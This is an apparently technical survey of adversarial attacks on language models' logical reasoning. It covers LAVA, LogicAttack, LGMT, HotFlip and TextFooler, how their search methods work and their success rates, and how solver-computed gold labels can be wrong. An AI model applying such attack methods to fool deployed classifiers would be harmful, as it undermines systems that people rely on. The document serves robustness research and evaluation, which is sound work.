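Completion fails for some circular rules. Suppose that after EquivSub, Dave is big if Erin is big, Erin is big if Dave is big, and nothing else supports either statement. Under the closed-world assumption, "Dave is big" and "Erin is big" are both false because neither has a proof. The completed program requires only that Dave is big if and only if Erin is, which is consistent with both being big. Z3 could prove neither "Dave is big" nor "Dave is not big", although the second is true under RuleTaker's semantics.

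### Whether the victim knows the convention

LAVA's victims learned the closed-world convention from examples. Clark and colleagues used 70% of each 100,000-question dataset for training, and half of the questions came from theories with negation. RoBERTa-large then answered 99.3% of unaltered test questions correctly, so it must have followed the convention in nearly all cases. The second premise is therefore well supported for this model, at least on puzzles that resemble its training data.

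The guarantee is less secure in *LogicAttack*. Nakamura and colleagues scored answers by propositional logic, but their prompt told GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 to answer "entailment" if "both sentences agree with each other". Two sentences can agree without either implying the other. The fine-tuned victim models had learned from human judgements about ordinary sentences, and Clark and colleagues note that in natural language inference, entailment covers whatever a person would typically infer, even if it does not strictly follow.

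An experiment by Nakamura and colleagues suggests how much this matters. They added three solved examples to the same prompts. All three were about a person on a horse jumping over a broken-down airplane, and none used any of the six inference rules.

| Model | Average ASR, no examples | Average ASR, three examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 59.7% | 19.5% |
| ChatGPT | 32.7% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 11.2% |

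Examples like these could show the models what the three answers meant but could hardly have taught them to reason by modus tollens, so many of the original attacks probably succeeded because the task was unclear. Others seem to have exposed real failures of reasoning. ChatGPT still got 90.9% of the modus tollens attacks wrong, whereas GPT-4's error rate on them fell from 50.6% to 12.3%.

### Whether "smart" means "intelligent"

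The solver's semantics also treat synonyms as unrelated terms. In ProbLog, changing "Mark is smart" to "Mark is intelligent" has the same effect as deleting the fact and adding an irrelevant one, such as "Mark is green", even though most English speakers would still accept the same conclusions.

RuleTaker's own vocabulary is a good argument for this convention. Its 14 attributes include both "kind" and "nice", and the generator treats them as independent. If the only information in a context is that Charlie is kind, "Charlie is nice" is false. A person can also be both red and blue. Training on these puzzles therefore gives a victim model many examples in which the usual relations between words do not apply. The convention also means that the tester does not have to decide how close in meaning two words must be, which would be hard to do consistently.

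Clark and colleagues wanted their models to tolerate differences in phrasing, so they asked crowdworkers to reword RuleTaker sentences and kept the original labels. In one paraphrase, "Charlie has green teeth" replaces "Charlie is green". They concede that strict deduction does not justify this step, but they regard the tolerance as desirable. A model trained partly on such paraphrases scored 98.8% on new ones. That model can treat different words as stating the same fact, which the solver's convention does not allow.

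"Intelligent" is also not one of RuleTaker's 14 attributes. The training data show that "kind" and "nice" are separate attributes, but not whether an unfamiliar word names a new attribute or an existing one. It is therefore reasonable for a victim model to treat "intelligent" as "smart", but doing so counts as an error under the solver's label.

A tester could avoid this by adding rules to the logic program, such as "smart people are intelligent" and its converse, so that the label still holds after the swap. But someone would have to choose the synonyms, and taking them from the attack program's word list would bring its mistakes, such as swapping "ride" for "motorbike", into the labels.

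The convention makes little difference to LAVA's own attacks, because their edits introduce no new attributes. It matters much more for synonym-swapping attacks, whose adjusted success rates depend directly on it.

### Contexts without a definite answer

The third premise can fail when rules with "not" depend on one another. Suppose a context contains only these two rules:

- If Erin is not quiet then Erin is kind.
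- If Erin is not kind then Erin is quiet.

The rules allow Erin to be kind and not quiet, or quiet and not kind, and give no reason to prefer either reading, so "Erin is kind" has no definite label. Totis, De Raedt and Kimmig (2023) explain in *SMProbLog* that ProbLog accepts a program only if it has exactly one two-valued well-founded model, meaning that a standard procedure for handling negation must settle every statement as true or false. Here the procedure leaves both "Erin is kind" and "Erin is quiet" undefined.

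Stratification rules out such cases. *Breaking the Negative Cycle* (Starup, Madsen and Lhoták, 2023) informally defines a stratified program as one with no recursion through negation. One can check this by drawing an arrow from each rule's conclusion to each of its conditions and marking the arrow negative if the condition contains "not". According to Strass, the program is stratified if and only if no loop of arrows includes a negative one. The two rules above form a loop with two negative arrows. In a stratified program, the solver can work in layers, finding everyone who is kind before it applies any rule about people who are not kind.

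LAVA's edits can create a negative loop in a context that had none. Consider two facts, "Erin is kind" and "Erin is quiet", and the rule "If someone is not kind then they are quiet". This context is stratified. If EquivSub replaces the first fact with "If Erin is quiet then Erin is kind", whether Erin is kind depends on whether she is quiet, which depends on whether she is not kind. The context still has a definite answer as long as "Erin is quiet" remains a fact, because she is then both quiet and kind. This is why Totis and colleagues describe the absence of negative loops as sufficient but not necessary for a definite answer.

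If SentElim then deletes "Erin is quiet", the context becomes a paradox. If Erin is not kind, she is quiet, and therefore kind. If she is kind, she must be quiet, but the only rule that could make her quiet applies to people who are not kind. Totis and colleagues illustrate the same problem with the barber paradox, in which a barber shaves exactly those men in the village who do not shave themselves, so he can neither shave himself nor leave himself unshaved.

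ProbLog cannot label under 2% of LAVA's altered samples because they contain negative loops. Counting these attacks as failures slightly lowers the reported ASR and means that an attacker gains nothing by producing paradoxes. Excluding them would raise the main result from 28.6% to at most 29.2%.

A more permissive solver would not supply the missing labels, because none of the alternatives below turns the two-rule example into a true-or-false question. Totis and colleagues extended ProbLog to handle negative loops. When a program has several consistent readings, their system gives each an equal probability, so "Erin is kind" would have a probability of one half in the two-rule example. When there is no consistent reading, it returns "inconsistent". *On the Semantics and Complexity of Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2017) compares two other semantics, one that keeps a set of probability distributions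 and one that always produces a single distribution.

A few of the original puzzles may have had this problem before any edits. Clark and colleagues meant to discard every unstratified theory, but *ProofWriter* reports that a bug in their checker let through some, which may have more than one valid set of answers. *ProofWriter* uses regenerated data to avoid the problem, but alexgaskell10's repository for LAVA downloads the original release.

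Edits can also produce contradictions. Suppose a context has the facts "Bob is green" and "Bob is not red" and the rule "If someone is not green then they are red". Deleting the first fact makes the rule apply, so Bob is red, which contradicts the second fact. As Totis and colleagues describe ProbLog's treatment of negative conclusions, "not red" overrides "red". A solver that follows this convention would return "false" for "Bob is red" without any warning. Gaskell and colleagues attribute their solver failures only to negative loops, so an attack like this could keep its label even though a reader would see the contradiction.

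### Whether the solver is right

ProbLog was designed for programs whose facts have probabilities. The facts in RuleTaker puzzles have no probabilities, so every query has a probability of either 1 or 0, which gives the label. The puzzles also have few names and attributes, so the solver must eventually have no new facts to derive. Solvers for richer logics can run out of time. If a tester drops the problems that time out, the remaining attacks will be biased towards problems that are easy for the solver.

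Researchers have searched especially hard for errors in SMT solvers such as Z3. These solvers check whether a set of formulas, which may involve numbers, text or other data, can all be true together. To test whether a context entails a query, a program gives the solver the context and the negation of the query. If the solver returns "unsat", meaning that they cannot all be true, the query follows. A wrong "unsat" leads the program to report a false entailment, and a wrong "sat" makes it miss a real one.

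In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) generated about ten million test formulas for Z3 and another solver, cvc5. They had a language model write programs that generate small formulas, inserted those formulas into ones that had exposed earlier bugs, and looked for crashes and disagreements between the solvers. They reported 45 bugs, of which developers confirmed 43 and had fixed 40 by the time of publication. Thirty-five were crashes, which leave an attack unlabeled but not mislabeled. In six cases, the solver correctly answered "sat" but gave an example that did not satisfy the formula. Only four bugs produced wrong answers, three of them in Z3. Of all the Z3 bugs they found, three dated back more than six years.

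Those figures do not give an error rate for ordinary use, because the tests were designed to provoke errors. The same applies to *Satisfiability Modulo Extensional Constant Arrays (Extended Version)* (2026), which compares solvers on specially crafted problems about arrays. Z3 answered "sat" on 31 problems that were unsatisfiable and "unsat" on 19 that were satisfiable. Solvers can also get simple formulas wrong. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports that Z3, in its default settings, answers "unsat" to a short formula about a set B, although B = {0, 1, 2, 3} satisfies it. It also reports wrong "unsat" answers from clasp, a solver for logic programs with negation. Such programs are much closer to RuleTaker's puzzles.

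A tester can reduce the risk by asking the solver for evidence. For "sat", the evidence is an example that makes every formula true. Another program can check the example by substituting it into the formulas. In *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026), this check caught 6,661 runs with wrong examples during a search for faster solver settings. Many of these runs were linked to a few unusual options, and the search accepted none of the changes that caused the wrong examples.

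For "unsat", the evidence is a proof. The solver records each step, and a much smaller program, the checker, confirms that every step is valid. The label then depends on the checker instead of the solver. Some researchers also prove mathematically that the checker is correct. *Sundance* (2026) cites one such checker for SMT solvers, called Logos. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, the verified checkers rejected every bad proof.

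A proof can be valid but be for the wrong problem. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* describes an input that makes some assumptions and later withdraws them. The only contradiction is among the withdrawn assumptions. A tool ignored the withdrawal, answered "unsat" and produced a proof, which the verified checker accepted. Every step of the proof was correct, but it was about a different set of formulas from the input.

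None of the known SMT bugs affects ProbLog, and most involve features, such as arrays and sets, that RuleTaker does not use. A "true" label in RuleTaker has a short proof that a simple program can verify. A "false" label is harder to certify, because it means that no proof exists. But Clark and colleagues' puzzles each have fewer than 100 possible facts, so a second, independently written program could list everything that follows and compare the result with ProbLog's. This would also help catch mistakes in the code around the solver, where the known bug in the RuleTaker data arose.

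## Errors between the logic and the English text

A solver cannot check that a logic program means the same as the English text given to the victim model. Mistakes can arise when translating logic into English (realisation) or English into logic (formalisation).

Some sentences can reasonably be formalised in more than one way. Suppose a text contains the sentences "Every club member either sings or dances" and "Ann is a club member who sings", and the query is "Ann does not dance". In English, "either ... or" sometimes allows both options and sometimes only one.

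| Reading | Formula for the first sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | ∀x (Member(x) → Sings(x) ∨ Dances(x)) | unknown |
| Exactly one | ∀x (Member(x) → Sings(x) ⊕ Dances(x)) | true |

In these formulas, ∀x means "for every x", ∨ means "or, possibly both", and ⊕ means "one or the other, but not both". The labels follow an open-world reading. A solver would correctly evaluate the formula in both rows, because whoever wrote the formula had already determined the label by choosing how to read the English.

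The risk of a mismatch is lowest when templates turn logic into text. It is higher when a language model writes the text, and highest when someone writes logic for an existing text.

### Text from templates

Because a template is a fixed pattern, a tester can check it once and rely on it for every sentence built from it, but an error in the template affects all of those sentences. For example, a template could produce the rule "If someone is not round and green then they are kind". In the program, the rule may cover people who are green but not round, while a reader may apply it to anyone who lacks at least one of those traits. If Erin is neither round nor green, the rule makes her kind only under the reader's interpretation. Checking a small sample of sentences would reveal this problem, and changing the pattern to "green and not round" would fix it in every sentence.

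LAVA's three edits add very little new wording, which leaves little room for mismatches between the logic and the English. Its victim models had also trained on RuleTaker's templates, so they could learn what an awkward phrase meant from many examples. But the texts are monotonous and can express only what the templates allow.

### Text from a language model

When the logic is more varied, researchers often have a language model write the English. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for logic-grounded metamorphic testing. Metamorphic testing is a software engineering method for testing programs whose correct output is hard to establish. The tester runs a program on two inputs whose outputs should be related in a known way, and looks for pairs that break the relation. In LGMT, the inputs are two versions of a reasoning problem that should have the same answer (true, false or unknown).

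Each problem comes with English text and formulas in first-order logic, which is richer than RuleTaker's language and can also express statements such as "there is at least one x". LGMT has 20 ways of rewriting the formulas, in four groups. The last column gives the average share of pairs on which the tested models changed their answer.

| What changes | Rewrites | Example | Pairs tested | Answers changed |
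|---|---|---|---|---|
| A formula | 10 | "if p then q" becomes "not p, or q" | 1,091 | 24.81% |
| Names | 2 | abstract symbols replace the predicates | 400 | 33.06% |
| The set of premises | 5 | the premises appear in a new order | 1,000 | 16.33% |
| The conclusion | 3 | q becomes "not not q" | 600 | 33.78% |

Renaming a predicate or adding an irrelevant premise produces a formula that is not strictly equivalent to the original, but neither change affects whether the conclusion follows. One of the ten formula rewrites had no suitable problem, so the tests covered 19 rewrites.

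After a rewrite, a language model translates the changed statements back into English. For example, "All citizens of Lawton Park use the zip code 98199" becomes a statement that every person either is not a citizen of Lawton Park or uses that zip code. According to *LGMT* (Zhou, Fang and Zheng, 2026), a companion paper about the software, the instructions forbid the model to simplify a statement, reorder its quantifiers ("for every" and "there is") or draw conclusions from it. All other sentences keep their original wording, so the model has fewer chances to introduce errors.

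Zhou and colleagues applied the rewrites to problems from three datasets, which gave 76,298 candidate pairs, and sampled up to 200 for each rewrite. Of the resulting 3,091 pairs, 2,673 came from FOLIO, a collection of reasoning problems with human-written annotations, while 325 came from ProverQA and 93 from LogicNLI. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025, asking them to reason step by step.

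| Model | Answers changed | Correct on the original | Correct on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 20.84% | 73.53% | 60.97% |
| o4-mini | 22.06% | 69.36% | 56.20% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 24.72% | 69.91% | 55.65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.43% | 65.38% | 52.38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.76% | 73.34% | 56.84% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 29.44% | 72.44% | 56.71% |

The figures in the first column do not depend on gold labels. If the two versions really have the same answer, a model that answers them differently must be wrong at least once, although the test cannot show on which version. The test also misses cases where a model gives the same wrong answer to both versions. Judged by the datasets' labels, these cases made up 13.85% to 22.19% of pairs, depending on the model.

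When Zhou and colleagues added solved examples to the prompt, GPT-5.2's rate of changed answers fell to 18.57% and DeepSeek Reasoner's to 20.45%, but DeepSeek Chat's rose slightly, to 25.98%. Even reordering the premises without altering any sentence changed 14.83% of answers on average. Part of this may be random variation. The researchers used the least random setting wherever the provider allowed it, but report no control in which a model answered the same text twice.

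Some of the new English text relies on knowledge from outside the problem. One rewrite adds "or False" to the conclusion, and Zhou and colleagues' example of it ends with "or five times five equals one". The added part is false by definition in the formula, but in the English it is false by arithmetic, which the premises do not mention. If the premises contradict the original conclusion, a very strict reader could therefore answer "unknown" instead of "false". This rewrite had the highest rate of changed answers, 37.50%, but most of those changes probably have other causes, since the models can do arithmetic.

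To find out how often the English was wrong, Zhou and colleagues randomly sampled 360 of the 4,613 changed answers. Another model, GPT-5.4, compared each new text with its rewritten formula and flagged 54 possible mismatches. People then checked those 54 and found four real mismatches. The audit also found one case in which the software had misread a model's answer, for a total of five false reports in 360, or about 1.4%.

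Nobody checked the other 306 texts by hand, so the 1.4% is accurate only if GPT-5.4 caught nearly every mismatch. Some evidence suggests that a model can do this. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) had the model Gemma 4 31B judge whether formulas matched English sentences in two datasets that contained many errors. It approved about half of the formulas, and more than 97% of those were correct. The audit's figure is therefore probably close to the truth for the errors it looked for, which were mismatches between the new text and the formula behind it.

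### Logic written for existing text

Each FOLIO problem has a set of English premises and one or more conclusions, with a formula for every sentence. People labeled each conclusion true, false or unknown. MALLS contains about 28,000 single sentences with formulas, all generated by GPT-4. Its creators reserved 1,000 pairs for testing, which they described as human-checked. Brunello and colleagues audited FOLIO's validation split and the first 100 MALLS test sentences.

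The two reviewers, a PhD student and a research fellow, had both studied logic. Each reviewed half of the material, then checked the other's half. In 9.1% of FOLIO cases and 7% of MALLS cases, they disagreed about whether the formula was correct and settled the disagreement by discussion.

The reviewers counted a formula as wrong if it was malformed, with problems such as unbalanced brackets or misspelled symbols, or if it did not match the meaning of the English. Errors in meaning were more common and harder to detect automatically. For example, MALLS contains the sentence "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities", but its formula means that if a vacation is relaxing, it includes those things. The reviewers did not count unusual but consistent choices as errors, such as treating "school events" as the name of a single thing.

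They also marked a sentence as ambiguous if it had several defensible formalisations that were not equivalent. "Either ... or" was one common cause. Another was "some" with a plural noun, which can mean at least one or at least two.

| | FOLIO validation split | MALLS sample |
|---|---|---|
| Entries reviewed | 275 | 100 |
| Wrong formulas | 117 (42.5%) | 42 (42%) |
| – malformed | 29 | 3 |
| – wrong meaning | 88 | 39 |
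| Ambiguous English | 49 (17.8%) | 51 (51%) |
| Ambiguous English and a wrong formula | 37 | 19 |

Most of the wrong formulas, 80 in FOLIO and 23 in MALLS, were translations of unambiguous English sentences, so the errors were not just a matter of interpretation. As a check on the method, the reviewers also audited 213 formulas from students' logic exercises that an automatic grader had approved, and found no errors. The exact counts still depend on judgement. An earlier version of *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reported error rates of 39% for FOLIO and 36% for MALLS.

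The FOLIO percentage also depends on whether entries or sentences are counted. The 275 entries consist of 202 conclusions, which are single sentences, and 73 sets of premises with about six sentences each. A whole set of premises counts as wrong if one sentence in it has a wrong formula. Brunello and colleagues calculate that about 18% of FOLIO's sentences have a wrong formula if each faulty set contains only one such sentence.

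A wrong formula does not always lead to a wrong label. In one FOLIO problem, the conclusion is that Bonnie often performs in school talent shows. Its formula uses the predicate "Perform", while the premises use "PerformOftenIn". A solver treats these as unrelated, so the premises could never establish the conclusion. The label "unknown" is still correct, because the English premises don't settle the question either.

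Brunello and colleagues found wrong labels on 17 of the 202 conclusions (8.4%). When they ran the solver Z3 on the original formulas, its answer differed from FOLIO's label 18% of the time. Most of these disagreements came from wrong formulas, but about 2% of cases needed background knowledge that the text did not state. MALLS has no such labels because its entries are single sentences with nothing to infer, so its errors affect only the formulas.

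Going by these figures, if a tester used FOLIO's original formulas in a system like LAVA, many gold labels would be wrong before the attacker made any edits. Roughly 10% of the solver's labels would be wrong (18% minus 8.4%) if the solver was right wherever the human label was wrong, and roughly 26% (18% plus 8.4%) if it disagreed only with correct human labels. An attacker that kept the most successful of several attempts would also tend to select these errors and wrongly count them as successes.

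The errors also distort scores on translation from English into logic. Brunello and colleagues gave three models a sentence and a list of symbols, asked for a formula, and used Z3 to check whether it was equivalent to the reference formula.

| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 52.1% | 68.0% |
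| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% |

The corrections raised every score, by up to 23 percentage points. The strongest model gained the most, presumably because more of its supposed mistakes were correct formulas that did not match a faulty reference. However, the corrected tests also gave the models corrected lists of symbols, which may have made the task easier. The scores also measure only how well models write formulas, so they do not show how much reasoning scores would change.

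### Wrong formulas in LGMT's sources

LGMT's audit compared each new text with its formula, but not the original English with the original formula. If the original formula is wrong, the new text can match the rewritten formula and still mean something different from the original English. A model that understands both texts will then give two different answers, and LGMT will report an inconsistency.

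Zhou and colleagues give an example where this appears to have happened, although they present it as a typical reasoning failure. One premise in the original reads "The state-of-the-art text summarization model is trained with machine learning algorithms". According to other premises, every such algorithm is supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement learning, and the summarization model uses neither of the last two. It follows that the summarization model was trained with supervised learning, and the tested language model correctly answered "true".

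The formula for the quoted premise is weaker than the English. It means only that if anything was used to train the summarization model, that thing is a machine learning algorithm. This would be true even if nothing had been used to train the summarization model. LGMT then replaced the predicates with abstract symbols and had a language model write new English from the formulas. The new conclusion is that at least one x has certain properties, but no premise guarantees that such an x exists. The tested model answered "unknown" and gave this reason.

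Checking the printed formulas by hand confirms that "unknown" is correct for the new text. The model was right both times, so the reported failure is spurious. A judge who compared the new text with its formulas would have found nothing wrong.

How often this happens depends on how many of LGMT's source formulas are wrong. Zhou and colleagues used 995 FOLIO problems but do not say which split they came from. The validation split that Brunello and colleagues audited has 202 conclusions, so at least 793 of the problems come from elsewhere, most likely the much larger training split. Some may come from the validation split, since the opening premise about machine learning also appears in the audit's list of ambiguous sentences.

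No one has audited the other splits in the same way, but FOLIO's creators divided the data at random, so the error rates are probably similar. Zhou and colleagues removed problems whose formulas their software could not read. That would have eliminated some malformed formulas, but not readable formulas with the wrong meaning.

Replacing predicates with abstract symbols should be the rewrite most affected by these errors, because it can require new English for every sentence, as it did in the machine learning example. The correct answer to the new text is whatever follows from the formulas, and by the estimate above, that differs from the correct answer to the original English in roughly 10% to 26% of FOLIO problems. Even a perfect reasoner would change its answer on those problems and appear inconsistent. The tested models changed their answers on 34.03% of the pairs with renamed predicates,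 so wrong formulas could account for a substantial part of those changes.

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the high rate that models depend more on familiar words than on logical structure. That may be true, but this result is weak evidence for it unless someone corrects the formulas.

Wrong formulas should matter less for rewrites that change only one statement, because about 18% of FOLIO's sentences have wrong formulas and only some of those errors affect the answer. Reordering the parts of an "and" or "or" statement should also require a new sentence, yet it changed only 18.92% of answers, not far above the 14.83% for reordering premises. Wrong formulas cannot explain the 14.83%, because reordering premises needs no new English. The finding that these models are often inconsistent therefore seems sound, though the rates for some rewrites are probably too high. Rerunning LGMT on the corrected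 formulas that Brunello and colleagues released would show by how much.

### Ways to catch the errors

A quick first check is to run the solver on a problem's original formulas and discard the problem if the result differs from the human label. This would have removed the machine learning example, whose label is "true" although its formulas yield "unknown", but not the problem about Bonnie, where the wrong formula gives the right answer. If an edit to that problem added a premise implying that Bonnie often performs, the solver would still wrongly return "unknown" because the predicates do not match.

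Rewriting only the changed sentences, as LGMT does, limits new errors in the English but leaves existing errors in the formulas. A tester could instead generate both versions of the text from the formulas, so that a wrong source formula would affect both equally and not create a false inconsistency. But the test would no longer use the original human writing, and the language model generating the text could introduce errors in any sentence.

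Another option is to formalise a text more than once and compare the results, as the HyperLogic system does with two independent formalisations. This catches an error only if the versions differ. If both translators read "either ... or" as "exactly one", their versions will agree on that point even if the writer meant to allow both.

In *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, Raza and Milic-Frayling (2025) check a formula against concrete examples instead of a second formula, a method they call semantic self-verification. A language model formalises each constraint in a problem, then writes one example that satisfies the constraint and one that violates it. The model also translates the examples into logic, and a solver checks that the formula allows the first and excludes the second.

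One problem, about technicians who repair radios, televisions and VCRs, includes the condition that "Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs". A faulty formula might require only that there is some type of machine that they do not both repair. The language model gives an example that violates the English condition, in which Stacy and Yolanda both repair televisions. The faulty formula allows this example, because there could be another type that they do not both repair, so the check fails. The system can then ask the model to correct the formula or try again with a different degree of randomness.

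With GPT-4, 25.0% of 204 FOLIO problems passed all the checks. The answers to these problems matched FOLIO's labels 98.0% of the time, and Raza and Milic-Frayling report 100% after correcting labels they found to be wrong. This precision may be slightly too high, because only a disagreement between answer and label prompts a closer look, so errors shared by both can be missed. On *ProofWriter* puzzles, whose English comes from templates, 75.2% passed. For a tester, the main drawback is that most of the FOLIO problems drop out, and those left may be the easier ones.

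Five wrong answers passed the checks when Raza and Milic-Frayling used a weaker model, GPT-3.5. In one case, the model treated "Gary is nice" and "Gary is kind" as the same fact, and neither of its examples involved someone who was nice but not kind. In another, it translated "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet" in both the formula and the example, so the two agreed. Two more errors came from constraints that the model added without any basis in the text. The method checks each constraint the model writes down, so it can also miss one the model leaves out.

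People can catch errors that these automatic checks miss, but reviewing every formula is slow. Brunello and colleagues therefore had a language model assess the formulas and suggest corrections, so that people could start with those it rated as wrong or uncertain. In a simulation with Gemma 4 31B, a reviewer had to check about 20% of the FOLIO entries to make 90% of the dataset correct, compared with 76% when starting from the original data and checking entries in random order. On the MALLS sample, about 5% was enough. The simulation assumed that the reviewer never made a mistake, but the two people who did the audit had initially disagreed on one in eleven FOLIO formulas.

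## Comparison with word-substitution search

Many automatic attacks on text classifiers swap words for similar ones until the classifier changes its answer, and keep the original label. They need no logic program, so they work on almost any text. Gaskell and colleagues ran two of these attacks, HotFlip and TextFooler, on the RuleTaker puzzles and used LAVA's solver to relabel the altered puzzles.

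### How HotFlip and TextFooler search

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a character-level news classifier. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the predicted topic from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. A brute-force search for the best single-character change would try every character at every position, which takes about 14,000 queries for a 200-character text and a 70-character alphabet.

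HotFlip avoids most of these queries by using the classifier's gradients, so it needs white-box access. Let J be the loss, a number that rises as the classifier's output gets further from the correct label. For each position in the text, the gradient has one entry per character, and replacing character a with character b raises the loss by roughly

∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a).

One forward and one backward pass through the classifier give all the entries, so the program can rank all 14,000 changes without trying them. To combine several changes, it extends only the ten most promising partial attacks at each step.

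The same calculation works for whole words, but Ebrahimi and colleagues warned that word swaps are much more likely to change the meaning. If "good" becomes "bad" in a film review, the classifier should change its answer. They therefore allowed a swap only if the two words had similar vectors and the same part of speech, among other limits. Under these rules, the attack succeeded on 41 reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labeled correctly.

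Gaskell and colleagues used a black-box variant of HotFlip from the OpenAttack toolkit. This variant replaces words with synonyms and finds the most damaging swap by brute force, without gradients. Its results therefore provide little evidence about the original gradient-based method.

TextFooler, from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, is a black-box attack that uses the victim's confidence scores. It works in four steps:

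1. Delete each word in turn and measure how far the victim's confidence in its answer falls. This ranks the words by influence.
2. For the most influential word, collect up to 50 words with similar vectors and discard those with a different part of speech.
3. Try each remaining candidate in the sentence, and discard it if a separate model rates the new sentence as too different in meaning.
4. If any candidate changes the victim's answer, keep the one closest in meaning and stop. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the victim's confidence most and move on to the next word.

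TextFooler cut the accuracy of the language model BERT from 89.4% to 4.0% on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with human entailment labels, using an average of 60 queries per pair. Jin and colleagues noted that substituting a word can change the correct answer, a weakness that matters for reasoning tasks. For example, if the premise is about a kid running, changing the hypothesis from "a kid is running" to "a girl is running" changes the correct answer from "entailment" to "neutral".

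### Attack success rate and its denominator

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks in which the victim's answer differs from the gold label. The adjusted ASR uses the same formula, but with the gold label that the solver recomputes for each altered input.

Gaskell and colleagues calculate the success rate over all attacks, including those on puzzles that the victim had already answered incorrectly. This has little effect for a victim with 99.3% accuracy but a large effect for their weakest victim, Distil-RoBERTa, which answers only 75.7% of unaltered puzzles correctly. An attacker that left every puzzle unchanged would have a 24.3% success rate against it.

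The published figures imply a range for the attack success rate on puzzles that each victim originally got right. The low end assumes the victim stayed wrong on every puzzle it had originally missed, and the high end assumes it got all of those right after the edits.

| Victim | Accuracy before attack | LAVA's ASR, all puzzles | ASR on puzzles first answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 99.3% | 28.6% | 28.1–28.8% |
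| RoBERTa-base | 97.9% | 30.1% | 28.6–30.7% |
| Distil-RoBERTa | 75.7% | 52.5% | 37.3–69.4% |

Distil-RoBERTa is more vulnerable than the other two even at the low end, but the apparent gap of about 24 percentage points between it and RoBERTa-large could be as small as 8 or 9. The *LogicAttack* experiments attacked only inputs the victim had classified correctly, which avoids this problem but means their success rates are not directly comparable with LAVA's.

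### Success rates after relabeling

Against RoBERTa-large, both word-substitution attacks seemed highly effective until the solver recomputed the labels.

| Attacker | ASR with original labels | Adjusted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 84% | 10.1% |
| HotFlip (black-box variant) | 81% | 21.5% |
| LAVA | not applicable | 28.6% |

TextFooler did better than HotFlip under the old labels and much worse under the new ones. Its adjusted rate is slightly below the 10.4% that Gaskell and colleagues got by choosing LAVA's edits at random.

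If both columns describe the same altered puzzles, at least 73% of HotFlip's apparent successes and 88% of TextFooler's were spurious. These are minimums because relabeling also adds some successes by exposing errors the old labels had hidden.

LAVA's lead over HotFlip is statistically significant but modest, at 7.1 percentage points. LAVA learned from recomputed labels, but Gaskell and colleagues do not say whether the other two attackers used those labels while searching or only in the final scoring. If only in the scoring, these attackers were searching for any change in the victim's answer, and the easiest way to change the answer of such an accurate victim is to change the correct answer. A word search that aimed for disagreement with the solver would then probably score higher than 21.5%.

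HotFlip had its own advantage, because it could test many swaps on the victim before choosing one. LAVA's figure comes from a single draw per puzzle, without feedback from the victim. LAVA also changed far more of the text, since its attacker can make up to seven edits.

### The effect of treating synonyms as unrelated

How far the rates fall depends heavily on the solver's convention that "smart" and "intelligent" are unrelated attributes. If every swap were a true synonym and the solver treated it as one, the adjusted rates would return to 81% and 84%.

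For a reader who accepts ordinary synonyms, the right figure therefore lies between the two columns of the table. Finding it would require judging each swap, and Gaskell and colleagues report no such breakdown. Some swaps would surely fail. Jin and colleagues list TextFooler errors such as "One man testify the ransom money to the other", where "testify" replaced "shows", and a man who "is motorcycle", where "motorcycle" replaced "biking".

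The victim model, RoBERTa-large, mostly followed the solver's convention, as its training would suggest. It agreed with the recomputed label on 89.9% of TextFooler's altered puzzles and 78.5% of HotFlip's. However, both programs search for swaps that change the model's answer and tend to find words that it treats as different, so this agreement does not show how it would handle a typical synonym.

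The original rate shows that a search can nearly always find a similar word that changes RoBERTa-large's answer, which would be a serious fault in a system meant to read people's own wording. The adjusted rate shows how often the victim breaks the rules it was trained to follow, and is the better measure of faulty deduction. Most word-substitution attacks are invalid under RuleTaker's semantics, but this may not be true in ordinary English.

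Replacing a word everywhere it occurs would avoid the dispute over whether synonyms count as the same predicate. If "intelligent" does not already appear and replaces "smart" in every fact, rule and query, the answer stays the same under either convention. HotFlip and TextFooler do not do this because they choose swaps one position at a time.

### Trade-offs between the methods

Word substitution needs no setup, but it must start a new search for every text. *White-to-Black* (2019) identifies this as a main drawback of the original HotFlip, which does not use the examples it has already attacked to improve later attacks. The paper proposes training a model on HotFlip's attacks. LAVA also trains its attacker in advance, but on the victim's responses.

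By a rough estimate, training LAVA's attacker takes fewer queries than running TextFooler on all 20,192 test puzzles. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler needs about two to eight queries per word. The puzzle about Dave has 59 words, including its query, so attacking it would take about 120 to 470 queries. LAVA's attacker made five passes through roughly 70,000 training puzzles. If it tried one set of edits per puzzle on each pass, training took about 350,000 queries, as many as TextFooler would use on 700 to 3,000 puzzles of that length.

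| | LAVA | HotFlip variant and TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Label validity | The solver computes a new label for each attack | The original label may be wrong unless the tester adds a solver |
| Sentence overlap with the original | 67.6% | 94.5% for HotFlip, 88.9% for TextFooler |
| Fluency | Templates keep the sentences grammatical | Some swaps produce ungrammatical or odd sentences |
| Range of tasks | Texts with a matching logic program | Almost any text classification task |
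| Victim queries per example | None to choose the edits, one to score them | About 120 to 470 for TextFooler on a 59-word puzzle (estimate) |
| Training the attacker | About 350,000 victim queries (estimate) | None |

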